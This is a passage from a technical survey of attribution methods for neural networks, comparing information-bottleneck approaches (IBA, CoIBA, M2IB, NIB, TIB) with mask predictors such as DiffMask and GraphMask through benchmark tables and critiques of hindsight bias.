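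Removing the most relevant tiles first could, on its own, give a high score to a map that highlights tiles with no real evidence, since small changes there can still disrupt the network. A second test therefore removes the least relevant tiles first. With a good map, the probability then stays high for as long as possible. A fast fall in the first test is evidence that the top tiles were necessary, and a slow fall in the second is evidence that they were sufficient. Both curves are rescaled so that 1 is the network's average confidence on intact images and 0 is its average output on fully degraded ones. The final score is the area between the two curves.

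The test used the ImageNet validation set and two networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. The last two rows of the table come from a different test, which covers 11,849 images in which a box around the labeled object fills less than a third of the picture. If the box contains n pixels, the result is the share of the n pixels with the highest attribution scores that fall inside it.

| Test | Random scores | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | GuidedGrad-CAM | IBA, β = 1/k | IBA, β = 10/k |
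|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.000 | 0.401 | 0.536 | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.541 | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.571 |
| VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.000 | 0.420 | 0.510 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.582 |
| VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.000 | 0.453 | 0.517 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.585 |
| ResNet-50, boxes | 0.167 | 0.372 | 0.465 | 0.468 | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| VGG-16, boxes | 0.167 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.566 | 0.593 |

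Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. Grad-CAM weights the last convolutional layer's activations by gradients. GuidedGrad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a modified way of sending gradients back to the pixels.

IBA led in five of the six rows. On ResNet-50 with 14×14 tiles, GuidedGrad-CAM was ahead by 0.004. IBA's leads in the rest of the tile test range from 0.008 to 0.027, but it had an advantage there because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by searching for the best degradation score, while the competing methods used their inventors' recommended settings. IBA is at least as good as GuidedGrad-CAM on this test, but the margin isn't convincing evidence that it is better.

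The lead on the box test is much larger, 0.152 over the best competitor on each network. However, this test measures whether a map agrees with people about where the object is. Schulz and colleagues note that a network might recognize a locomotive by its tracks, and a faithful map of that network would score badly.

A high degradation score doesn't establish faithfulness. In another experiment, maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed as more and more of the network's weights were replaced with random numbers, so those maps can't depend much on what the network has learned. Yet a method that combines guided backpropagation with another technique had the highest degradation score on ResNet-50 with 14×14 tiles.

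### The same bottleneck in BERT

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies IBA to BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it for several classification tasks. The noise formula is the same. Each token's score is the sum of the information in all the numbers of the hidden state at its position. The paper's derivation of the bound gives the dropped term as KL(Q ‖ P) instead of KL(P ‖ Q). This makes the equation wrong, but the bound still holds because both divergences are at least zero.

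They placed the noise after layer 9, one of the layers where it worked best, and removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores. The table shows how far the unmodified model's probability for the target class then fell. LIME, one of the other methods compared, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
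| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

On IMDB film reviews, the fall was 0.229 for IBA and 0.090 for integrated gradients. IBA also led on MNLI and RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On AG News, where the model assigns a topic to a news article, IBA did worse than both competitors. No method changed the prediction much there, possibly because so many of an article's words indicate its topic that removing a tenth of the words makes little difference.

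These numbers cover only the removal of the most relevant tokens, so they give little evidence about whether those tokens would have been sufficient on their own. Also, the test deletes the original words, but the method scores hidden states by adding noise after nine layers, when each state has already collected information from other positions. The good result on IMDB suggests that, at layer 9, the state at a word's position is still strongly related to that word.

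### How much noise a word can take

A year before IBA, Guan and colleagues measured how much noise each word vector can take before a chosen hidden state s changes. They don't damp the signal. Each word i has its own noise level σᵢ, and the loss is

Σᵢ (−ln σᵢ) + c · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖²,

where x̃ is the sentence with noise, Φ(x̃) is the hidden state it produces, and the constant c sets the balance. The first term falls as the noise grows, and the second rises as the hidden state moves. In their example, "It is very funny!", the word "It" can take a lot of noise, so its σ becomes large. The σ of "funny" stays small because the hidden state depends on it.

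They turn σᵢ into an entropy, a measure of how much about the word the hidden state has discarded. For word vectors of K numbers it is

(K/2) · ln(2πe) + K · ln σᵢ.

This scale has no natural zero. Doubling σᵢ adds K bits, and so does a change of units that doubles every number in the vectors. IBA compares the signal with a reference distribution in the same units, so its value in bits doesn't depend on the units, and zero always means that no information got through.

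In one test, Guan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to write sequences of four letters in reverse, which it did with 81.21% accuracy. When the network had received "c, b" as its output so far, the last hidden layer mainly retained those two letters and "a, b, c" from the input. The network needs these letters to identify its position in the sequence and write "a" next. Gradients showed the same pattern less clearly.

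Another test compared sentiment classifiers trained with different penalties on large weights. At the strongest penalty, the classifier's last hidden layer retained only the word "rare" from one sentence. At half that penalty, the layer also retained "charm" but not "memorable". Guan and colleagues suggest that losing such words may explain why the heavily penalized models were less accurate.

Both tests rely on looking at pictures of the scores, and Jiang and colleagues object that the work has no quantitative evaluation. The method also gives a high score to a word that the hidden state retains but the output layer does not use.

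### One mask for several layers

IBA is applied at a hidden layer, and the user of a deep network must choose which one. The resulting map then has to be stretched to the size of the input. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that this stretching is an approximation and works only in convolutional networks, where each grid location still corresponds to a patch of the image. The paper's method, InputIBA, first identifies the deep features that the prediction depends on, then puts a bottleneck on the input that passes only the pixels that produce those features.

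*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied how the choice of layer affects attribution maps for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. For one picture, the map from the second layer marked a barrel, the map from the fifth marked the tops of the wheels, and the map from the eighth marked the bottoms. The farther apart two layers were, the less their maps agreed. No single layer was best for most images, so always using the same layer would not settle the choice.

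One remedy is to run IBA at every layer and combine the maps, but this multiplies the computation. Hong and colleagues found that it improved the scores only for images the model classified with high confidence.

Their own method, CoIBA, adds noise at a series of layers in the same run but gives each patch a single gate that applies to all of them. A patch can lose its signal only if that signal is unnecessary at every layer in the series. Normally, the optimizer would have to balance a separate information penalty for each layer. Hong and colleagues argue that the information passing the first noisy layer is an upper bound on the average over the series, so they penalize only the first layer's information and need only one β.

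On a standard vision transformer, removing the highest-scoring pixels left an average target score of 13.01 with CoIBA and 17.23 with single-layer IBA (lower is better). Restoring the highest-scoring pixels first gave 62.58 and 59.06 (higher is better). CoIBA's guarantee is also broader, since a patch with no signal was unnecessary at every layer in the series, but it still applies to the network with noise added.

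### Images, captions and pairs that don't match

Image-text models such as CLIP have no class label to preserve. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted the bottleneck to this case with M2IB, which uses the caption as the target when explaining the image, and vice versa.

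Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object to the bottleneck itself because its random noise makes the maps vary between runs and the choice of β can change an explanation completely. They also point out that a KL divergence is never negative, so the method can't show that a feature counted against the match between image and text. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

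Their replacement, NIB, has one gate λ for all features at once. They let the variance of the noise shrink to zero, so that the features become λz, and move λ from 0 to 1. Each feature's score is its contribution to the change in the match along the way:

score of feature i = zᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂zᵢ dλ,

where S is the match. The scores can be negative, they add up to the total change in S, and no β appears.

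This is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, with a zero vector as the starting point. It therefore has the same problems as zero replacement and keeps little of the bottleneck method. Without noise, shrinking λ no longer restricts information, so the scores are not in bits and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Zhu and colleagues report that NIB improved attribution by an average of 9% for images, 58.83% for text and 63.95% in speed. On the web-image dataset Conceptual Captions, keeping only the high-scoring parts of the text lowered the match by 0.27 with NIB and by 1.71 with M2IB. Other methods beat NIB on some tests. On ImageNet, for example, an older method based on random masks was slightly better at finding image regions whose removal raises the match (54.0 against 53.1).

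Two further results make the theory look less secure. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 should approximate the integral better, but it worsened the result from 0.21 to 0.47. The method no longer has β, but the choice of layer matters a great deal. On ImageNet, the loss for text was 0.42 at layer 9 and 2.42 at layer 6.

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, start from a different problem, which is that captions from the web often don't describe their images. If a photograph of a dog comes with a sentence about a bus, a bottleneck that has to preserve the match will still keep something, and the map will highlight a region as if it were evidence. They show that the term for preserving the match splits into one part from well-matched pairs, one from mismatched pairs, and one that depends on how the two mix. The usual objective rewards all three, including accidental correlations.

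TIB predicts a variance for each sample. A high variance puts less weight on preserving the match and strengthens the noise in the features that the mask removes. A separate penalty stops the variance from growing without limit. On RefCOCO, a dataset of images with marked objects, Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between maps and objects for accurate captions and for two kinds of misaligned ones.

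| Caption | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 14.20 | 11.96 | 16.26 |
| Selective bias | 11.76 | 9.72 | 14.21 |
| Perturbation bias | 8.73 | 7.08 | 11.83 |

The lead over M2IB on aligned captions is 2.06 points, about as large as M2IB's own standard deviation over five runs (2.18). The lead grows to 3.10 points on perturbed captions, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. The learned variance also seems to track mismatch and not just difficulty. When a language model rewrote captions to be vaguer but still correct, the variance started high and fell with more optimization, whereas it stayed high for wrong captions.

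Two teams reached opposite conclusions about the older methods, NIB and M2IB. Zhu and colleagues found NIB far better than M2IB on the text side of Conceptual Captions, while Huang and colleagues found it worse on their own sample of the same dataset, with losses of 1.13 for NIB, 0.90 for M2IB and 1.10 for TIB. A single benchmark is therefore not enough to choose among these three methods.

### Keeping the noise

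Methods that add noise can also give signed scores. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) starts from pure noise and gradually narrows it around the real image. The method averages the model's output over the noise at each stage and divides the change in that average among the pixels. The scores add up to the total change, as in integrated gradients, but the method never relies on the model's output for a single odd input on the path. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it came first or second on every measure, with the largest leads on those that use the sign. It takes 500 noisy samples per image, compared with IBA's 100 model runs, and the paper didn't compare its results with IBA's.

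All of these methods leave the gap in the original guarantee, because they explain a network that was trained without noise. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises this objection to IBA and CoIBA and instead adds the bottlenecks during training. The model is a small vision transformer with 36 attention heads, and training penalizes each head for every bit it sends.

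The model classified 69.2% of images correctly with the heads removed, and an ordinary version reached 78.2%. About one nat for every ten patches was enough to gain one or two points over the version without heads. In such a model, a head that sends zero bits contributes nothing, since the noise is part of the model and there is no noise-free version in which the head might do more. As with rationale models, the drawback is that the explanation applies to the new network, which was about one point less accurate than the ordinary one even with no penalty on information.

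## Fitting one mask per example or training a network to predict masks

An optimizer can search for new gates for every sentence, or it can train a small network, called a mask predictor, once to output the gates for any later sentence. Training the predictor over a whole dataset is called amortization because the training computation is spread over many explanations. The motive is usually speed, but De Cao and colleagues also wanted to avoid hindsight bias, the mistake of calling a part unused because the prediction stays the same without it.

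### What erasure misses in the counting task

In the counting task from the first section, the model decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 4, erasure search keeps only one 8, although the model had to count all three 8s and the 1.

De Cao and colleagues designed the network so they could work out the correct attribution. Its first layer combines one digit at a time with the query, which specifies the two digits to compare, and outputs a hidden state of two numbers. This layer can't count because it handles each digit separately. A recurrent layer then reads the hidden states in order, and its last state determines the answer. When they plotted the two-number states, a straight line separated the digits in the query from the others. The first layer therefore picks out the queried digits and the recurrent layer counts them, and the prediction depends equally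 on the hidden state of every 8 and every 1.

They compared each method's scores with this correct attribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when they don't overlap. In the example, the correct attribution gives 0.25 to each 8 and to the 1. Erasure gives 1 to a single 8, so its divergence from the correct attribution is 0.38. The averages over the whole test set were as follows.

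| Method | Divergence from the correct attribution |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Noise on each vector (Guan and colleagues) | 0.24 |
| Information bottleneck (Schulz and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

Both noise methods fitted their masks to each sequence separately for 500 steps and gave low scores to some digits the model had to count. Integrated gradients doesn't search for a small subset, so its error must have another cause.

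DiffMask's perfect score follows almost directly from the design of the task. Because the first layer handles digits separately, all three 8s have exactly the same hidden state. DiffMask's predictor computes each gate from one hidden state, so it has to keep all three 8s or drop them all. It also has to keep the 1, because the 1s in the sequence 8, 1, 1, 1, 4 have the same hidden state as the 1 in the first sequence, and dropping them would change the answer from "no" to "yes". The rule that keeps the fewest digits and still works for the whole dataset is to keep every 8 and every 1 and drop the 4. In a transformer, two copies of a word usually have different hidden states, so a predictor can give them different gates.

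### What the predictor can read

DiffMask trains a separate predictor for each layer. The predictor takes a token's input vector and its hidden state after that layer, and outputs the location γ of the token's Hard Concrete gate. For a 12-layer BERT classifier, each predictor has one hidden layer of 192 units and about 295,000 weights. The optimizer adjusts these weights and the replacement vector over the whole training set, using the same L0 penalty and limit on KL as before, while the classifier stays fixed.

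The predictor must receive nothing from layers above the one under study. The training loss compares the masked output with the original output. But for a new sentence the predictor has no access to the output, so the gate depends only on information available in the model by that layer. De Cao and colleagues describe a general predictor that can use all hidden states up to that layer. The version they built is stricter and computes each gate only from the states at its own position.

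Sharing weights across examples is a second restriction, because a small network can't store a separate solution for every sentence. The replacement vector also has to be shared, since a vector fitted to one example can contain the answer.

The methods also differ on a real model, a 24-layer BERT that has to find where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl in a passage that also mentions the Panthers' practice site and both teams' hotels. Exact erasure keeps little more than the answer and discards the question, and gates fitted to this one example do much the same. The amortized mask keeps the question, the word for practicing in both sentences, and the names that could have been the answer. It's hard to believe that the model didn't use the question, so the amortized mask looks better, but there is no known correct attribution to compare it with.

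The restriction also weakens in higher layers. After the last layer, the hidden states contain nearly everything that determines the output, so a predictor that reads them has almost as much information about the answer as an optimizer that is given it. The comparison in the counting task covered only the states after the first layer, where the restriction is strict.

### The Readout Bottleneck

Schulz and colleagues also trained a mask predictor, the Readout Bottleneck, which can read layers after the one that receives the noise. The method first runs the classifier without noise and collects activations from several layers. On ResNet-50, these are the layer that will receive the noise, three later layers, and the final layer, which outputs the class scores. A network of three 1×1 convolutions, each combining the activations at one location, then turns the collected activations into gates.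 The classifier runs again with the noise added.

The table compares it with masks fitted to each image at the same β, using the tile and box tests from the previous section.

| Test | Fitted to each image | Readout Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 |
| VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 |
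| ResNet-50, boxes | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| VGG-16, boxes | 0.593 | 0.437 |

The predictor did worse on every test, but the two methods differ in more than how they find the mask. The Readout Bottleneck adds its noise at an earlier layer in both networks. The fitted masks also have an advantage because their loss includes the correct label, whereas the readout network doesn't receive the label of a new image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 66.0% with the readout network's masks. The box test measures how well a mask locates the labeled object, so knowing the label probably helps there too.

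Schulz and colleagues recommend fitting a mask to each image separately because this performs better and is more flexible. This method requires only the mean and variance of the activations, whereas the Readout Bottleneck needs a second network trained on the full training set. Once trained, however, the readout network produces a heatmap in a single pass.

De Cao and colleagues object that reading later layers makes the Readout Bottleneck prone to hindsight bias. Because the readout network receives the class scores as input, it can learn to remove whatever isn't needed once the final answer is known. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it by training the same predictor with and without the later layers.

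### GraphMask

Better evidence on amortization comes from a related method for graph neural networks. These networks hold a vector for every node and update it in each layer with messages sent along the edges. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask, which puts a gate on every edge in every layer. When a gate closes, a learned vector replaces the message. Deleting the edge would instead change the number of messages a node receives, which can disturb the network even if the message was irrelevant. GraphMask's predictor computes each gate from the two nodes' states and the message between them, without access to later layers.

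In the first test, a variant of the counting task, between 6 and 12 colored edges lead to a central node, and the network determines whether one color occurs more often than another. The trained network classified every example correctly, so it must use all the edges of both colors. In the table, precision is the share of kept edges that belong in the correct attribution, and recall is the share of the correct edges that the method kept.

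| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortized | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer, an earlier method, fits soft gates to the edges of one graph at a time. Like erasure, it almost never keeps a wrong edge but misses five-sixths of the right ones. The network needs only one edge of the more common color to answer "yes", and no edges at all to answer "no".

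The two GraphMask rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of gates and the same penalty. Amortization raises F1 from 41.2 to 99.4. As in the digit task, though, the task's design helps the predictor. Each message depends only on the query and the edge's color, so edges of the same color have to get the same gate.

The information bottleneck row shows that amortization alone is not enough. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the Readout Bottleneck for this test by removing its access to later layers, so it was amortized under the same rule as GraphMask, but it reached only 52.6. The paper doesn't explain the failure. A possible reason is that the network sums its messages, and random noise may disturb a sum more than a constant vector does. Integrated gradients did well without training a predictor, but it needed a cutoff tuned on validation data, and no single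 cutoff worked for graphs of every size.

### Which layer the edges come from

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions from WikiHop, a dataset in which the evidence is spread over several documents. The nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Edges connect mentions that have the same wording, appear in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth type connects all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2%, so the mask had already removed most of the edges that could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

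No correct attribution exists for this network, so the researchers removed all the edges in one layer at a time and checked whether the scores matched how much each removal hurt the network's performance.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost without the layer's edges (points) | 25.9 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Amortized GraphMask, share of kept edges | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
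| GraphMask fitted to each example, share of kept edges | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% |
| GNNExplainer, share of total score | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Integrated gradients, share of total score | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |

Masks fitted to each example put 91% of their edges in the top layer and almost none in the bottom layer, although removing the top layer lowers performance by 7 points and removing the bottom layer lowers it by 26. The researchers traced this pattern in GNNExplainer to hindsight bias. A few top-layer edges leading into the predicted answer are usually enough to reproduce it, much as an answer span alone is enough for a text model. Integrated gradients underestimates the importance of information that has to pass through several layers, because it scales down the edges in all layers together.

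The network answered 45.2% of questions correctly with every edge in all three layers dropped, but only 33.1% with just the bottom layer's edges dropped. Lost information can't explain this difference, since dropping every edge removes more. The likely reason is that the test on all three layers replaced the dropped messages with GraphMask's learned vectors, while the test on the bottom layer left them out. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect missing messages rather than missing evidence. The amortized masks still agree with the order of the layers, but the sizes of the losses are less reliable.

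GraphMask also kept some of the edges between mentions that refer to the same thing, which corrected an earlier conclusion about the network. The network's developers had found that removing all of these edges hardly changed accuracy, which suggested that they contributed little. Only 2.3% of the ones GraphMask kept connected mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4% in the full dataset. The network seems to rely on these edges in harder cases, where matching words is not enough.

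GraphMask removed even more of the messages in a network that labels who did what to whom in a sentence. It kept 4% of them, and F1 fell from 87.1% to 86.6%. The network already had its own gate on every message, but those gates mostly rescale messages, so a low value doesn't mean that the network can do without that message. Dropping the messages with the lowest gate values lowered F1 by 16.1% after removing only 42% of the edges.

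### When the smallest subset is the right answer

Fitting a mask to one example is reasonable if someone wants to know what would have been enough to produce the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that a prediction can have more than one correct attribution. They use a program that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7.

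The minimal sufficient subset is "nice". Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as correct. The subset shows which word is enough for this prediction, and the Shapley values show that the program would use "good" if "nice" were missing.

In this case, the minimal subset is also the better description of what the program did, because the program stops at "nice" and never reaches the rule for "good". A predictor that reads one word at a time would have to keep "good", since other reviews contain "good" without "nice". Amortization would therefore credit a word the program didn't use. The counting task has the opposite structure, and a good result on it doesn't guarantee a good result on every model.

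However, a minimal subset can also mislead, and readers can't tell from the subset alone. Camburu and colleagues describe a program that adds up sentiment scores for different aspects of a beer. For an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The program uses all three aspects, but the minimal subset contains only the appearance. The smell and taste drop out because their scores cancel, just as the 1 drops out of the counting task.

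Removing words can even make a subset sufficient because of a word the original computation didn't use. Another of their programs scores taste by the nearest sentiment word. Given "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", it uses the first "amazing". If that word and "smell" are removed, the second "amazing" becomes the nearest one to "Tastes" and produces the same score. An optimizer that finds this subset has found a sufficient one, but it highlights the second "amazing", which played no part in the original score.

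### Tokens that a weak predictor keeps

A predictor can also keep a token because its input lacks the information needed to identify the token as dispensable. In the counting task, DiffMask keeps every digit when its predictor receives only the input vectors, because a digit's vector doesn't indicate which digits are in the query. The 4 gets the same score as the 8s, but this doesn't show that the model used the 4 to reach its answer.

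In DiffMask, a kept token means only that the predictor could not establish from the states at a given layer that the token was dispensable. De Cao and colleagues go further and treat the mask as evidence of what the model "knows" at that layer, but the mask also depends on the predictor, since a larger network might find information that a small one misses. They report that the results hardly changed with other architectures, which makes it less likely that the predictor seriously lacks capacity.

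Comparing an amortized mask with one fitted to the same example gives some idea of the possible error. The extra tokens in the amortized mask include some that the model used and some that the predictor couldn't rule out, and the comparison alone can't separate them. Dropped tokens are easier to interpret. If the output is preserved without them, the model can do without them, and the information at that layer was enough for the predictor to identify them.

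### Inputs unlike the training data

A mask fitted to one example fails only if the optimizer fails on that example, whereas a trained predictor can also fail because the example is unusual. Sarpong and Commey point out that the predictor is another model that somebody has to validate.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, studied this problem with networks trained to predict Shapley values. In one case, a classifier labeled a lukewarm pizza review as negative. A slow, accurate method gave weight to the words "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than". An explainer's average error across reviews can look acceptable even when an individual explanation is this far off.

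They use two methods to estimate which explanations are likely to be bad. The first is to train 20 explainers from different random seeds and measure how much they disagree on an input. The second is to train another network to predict the explainer's error. Keeping only the half of the inputs with the lowest estimated error reduced the mean squared error from 0.11 to 0.07 on Yelp reviews and from 0.032 to 0.007 on Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of news articles, from 0.032 to 0.025.

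For the remaining inputs, they compute a rough explanation by sampling and average it with the predicted one, using weights chosen on held-out data. The average was better than the rough explanation alone, even when the rough one was worse than the predicted one. Doing this for only 20% of the inputs improved the worst explanations on all four datasets.

These experiments used Shapley values, which can be checked against a slow calculation. A mask predictor trained to avoid hindsight bias can't be checked this way, because fitting a mask to the difficult example would bring the bias back. A user can still run the model on the masked input and compute the KL divergence from the original output, which takes one model run. If the divergence exceeds the margin, the predictor has removed too much, and it is safer to reopen the gates with the highest scores until the output recovers than to fit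 a new mask. This check can't detect a mask that keeps too much.

### Costs and how to choose

Training a predictor saves computation only if it will explain enough examples. De Cao and colleagues trained the predictors for their sentiment classifier with 100 passes over 8,544 sentences, or 854,400 steps if each sentence counts as one. At 500 steps per sentence, the number they used for the rival methods in the counting task, the same work would fit masks to about 1,700 sentences. For question answering, they made one pass over 86,706 questions for each layer of a 24-layer model. Counting the input vectors as a layer, that is as much work as fitting masks to about 4,300 questions at 500 steps each. These figures are rough because some steps take more computation than others.

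GraphMask has similar kinds of computing requirements. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran every experiment on one graphics card, and each GraphMask training step took at most twice as long as one for the network under study.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) report measured times for image models in *Learn to Rank*. They trained a network to rank pixels so that removing the top-ranked ones quickly lowers the class probability and restoring them quickly raises it. The score in the table is the average class probability while restoring pixels minus the average while removing them, so higher is better.

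| Method | Seconds per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing each image separately (MDA) | 13.6 | 0.456 |
| Removing sets of image patches (TIS) | 1.17 | 0.496 |
| Trained network | 0.016 | 0.473 |
| Trained network plus three steps on the image | 0.55 | 0.527 |

These times leave out the training of the network, which took one pass over the ImageNet training set.

Here the trained network beats per-image optimization, unlike the Readout Bottleneck, but it has the advantage of being trained on the same measure used to test it. Starting from the network's predicted mask and adding three optimization steps looks like a good compromise when quality matters more than speed. But Schinagl and colleagues have to retrain their network for every new classifier, and they need images typical of that classifier's training data.

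Their network doesn't protect against hindsight bias either, because it processes the image with a separate vision model and takes the class to explain as an input. L2X, an earlier text selector, partly shares this problem because it is also separate from the model it explains. Predictors like these produce explanations faster than an optimizer, but they can still select the same small subsets.

Predictors can be much smaller when they only estimate the effect of removing regions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses one weight for each attention head in each layer and fits the weights to the measured effects of 32 random masks per training example.

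For a handful of decisions, fitting each mask separately takes less compute and requires no training set. It is also the right way to find a small set of words that would have been enough for the decision, as long as the reader knows that the model may have used others. For thousands of decisions, a trained predictor takes less compute, and if speed is the only concern, it can read any layer.

To find out what the model used, a researcher should train the predictor on a varied dataset, restrict it to the layer under study, and check the KL divergence on each new example. For a question about a whole task, the researcher can instead train one mask over the model's components, as *Matryoshka attribution* does.

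## Reading at which layer a decision forms

De Cao and colleagues trained a mask predictor at every layer and compared the masks to trace how a decision develops with depth. They masked the input in one procedure and the hidden states in another. Both procedures produce a heatmap of tokens against layers, but a low score means something different in each.

### Dropping a token or dropping its state

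In the first procedure, the predictors use the hidden states up to layer ℓ to compute a mask over the input. The model then runs again from the beginning, with the replacement vector in place of every dropped token. If a token's score first becomes low at layer 9, the states at layer 9 contain enough information for a predictor to identify that the token can be dropped, which the predictors at lower layers could not do.

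The second procedure masks the hidden states of layer ℓ. The layers below run as usual, a vector learned for that layer replaces each dropped state, and the model recomputes everything above. A low score means the model can produce its output without what it has stored at that position and layer.

| | Input masks | State masks |
|---|---|---|
| What the method drops | Tokens | Hidden states after layer ℓ |
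| What the model recomputes | All layers | The layers above ℓ |
| How layers combine | Votes from the input up to ℓ multiply | Each layer has its own mask |
| What a low score at ℓ suggests | The states up to ℓ identify the token as dispensable | The output doesn't need the information stored there |

Input masks and hidden-state masks can give different results for the same word. In the sample sentence, the classifier may need the token "great" whichever layer the predictors use. But the hidden state at that position can become unnecessary halfway through the layers, once attention has copied the sentiment to another position. A researcher who looked only at the state masks might wrongly conclude that the word had little influence.

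### Why a token's score can only fall

In the input procedure, every layer casts a vote on every token, and the gate is the product of the votes so far:

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ · vᵢ⁽¹⁾ · … · vᵢ⁽ℓ⁾.

A single vote of zero drops the token for that layer and all higher ones. Suppose the chance of a non-zero vote on "also" is 0.99 at the input vectors, 0.9 after layer 1 and 0.4 after layer 2. The method draws the votes independently, so the chances multiply. The score of "also" is 0.99 at the input, 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 after layer 1, and 0.891 × 0.4 = 0.356 after layer 2. If the chance after layer 3 is 1, the score stays at 0.356.

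Because of the product, the score can never rise, whatever the model computes. A downward curve is therefore no evidence that the model gradually narrows down its input, but the locations of the large drops are informative.

Even a steady decline can mislead, because the score is a product of many votes. A 24-layer model has 25 votes, counting the one on the input vectors. If every vote gave a token a 0.95 chance of being kept, the final score would be 0.28, even though no layer provided strong evidence against the token. The votes of higher layers are also hard to interpret alone, because once the product is near zero, a later vote hardly changes the mask, so training hardly adjusts that vote.

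The drop can also come late, because each vote depends only on the states at the token's own position. For example, the states of the question words might already determine by layer 8 which of two hotels is irrelevant, but that hotel's score can't reflect this until attention has carried the information to the hotel's position.

### Sentiment: markers that matter only as states

Masking 46.3% of the input tokens did not lower the 12-layer sentiment classifier's F1 score. Masking 67.6% of the hidden states did not lower the F1 score either, leaving it at 38.9%. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states, so the heatmaps don't depend much on the seed.

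BERT adds a start marker to every input and a separator at the end of each text. The input masks dropped both, but the state masks treated their hidden states as the most important. This makes sense because the markers are the same in every input, so they carry no information about a particular sentence, but their hidden states collect information from the other words. The classifier makes its prediction from the start marker's last state, and De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the separator to gather information too. This gathering continued at layer 12, where almost all the other states had become dispensable.

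The last layer also provides a check with a known answer, because the classifier uses only the start marker's final state and no other state at that layer can affect the output. DiffMask gave that state the highest score in its layer 99% of the time, compared with 71% for the information bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues. The check is easy, but a method that failed it would be hard to trust at layer 6, where the right answer is unknown.

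Across the validation set, the input masks dropped determiners, punctuation and pronouns and kept adjectives and nouns. Words that annotators had rated strongly positive or negative were kept for more layers than neutral ones. This agrees with how people judge sentiment, so the masks are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

### Question answering: when a rival answer drops out

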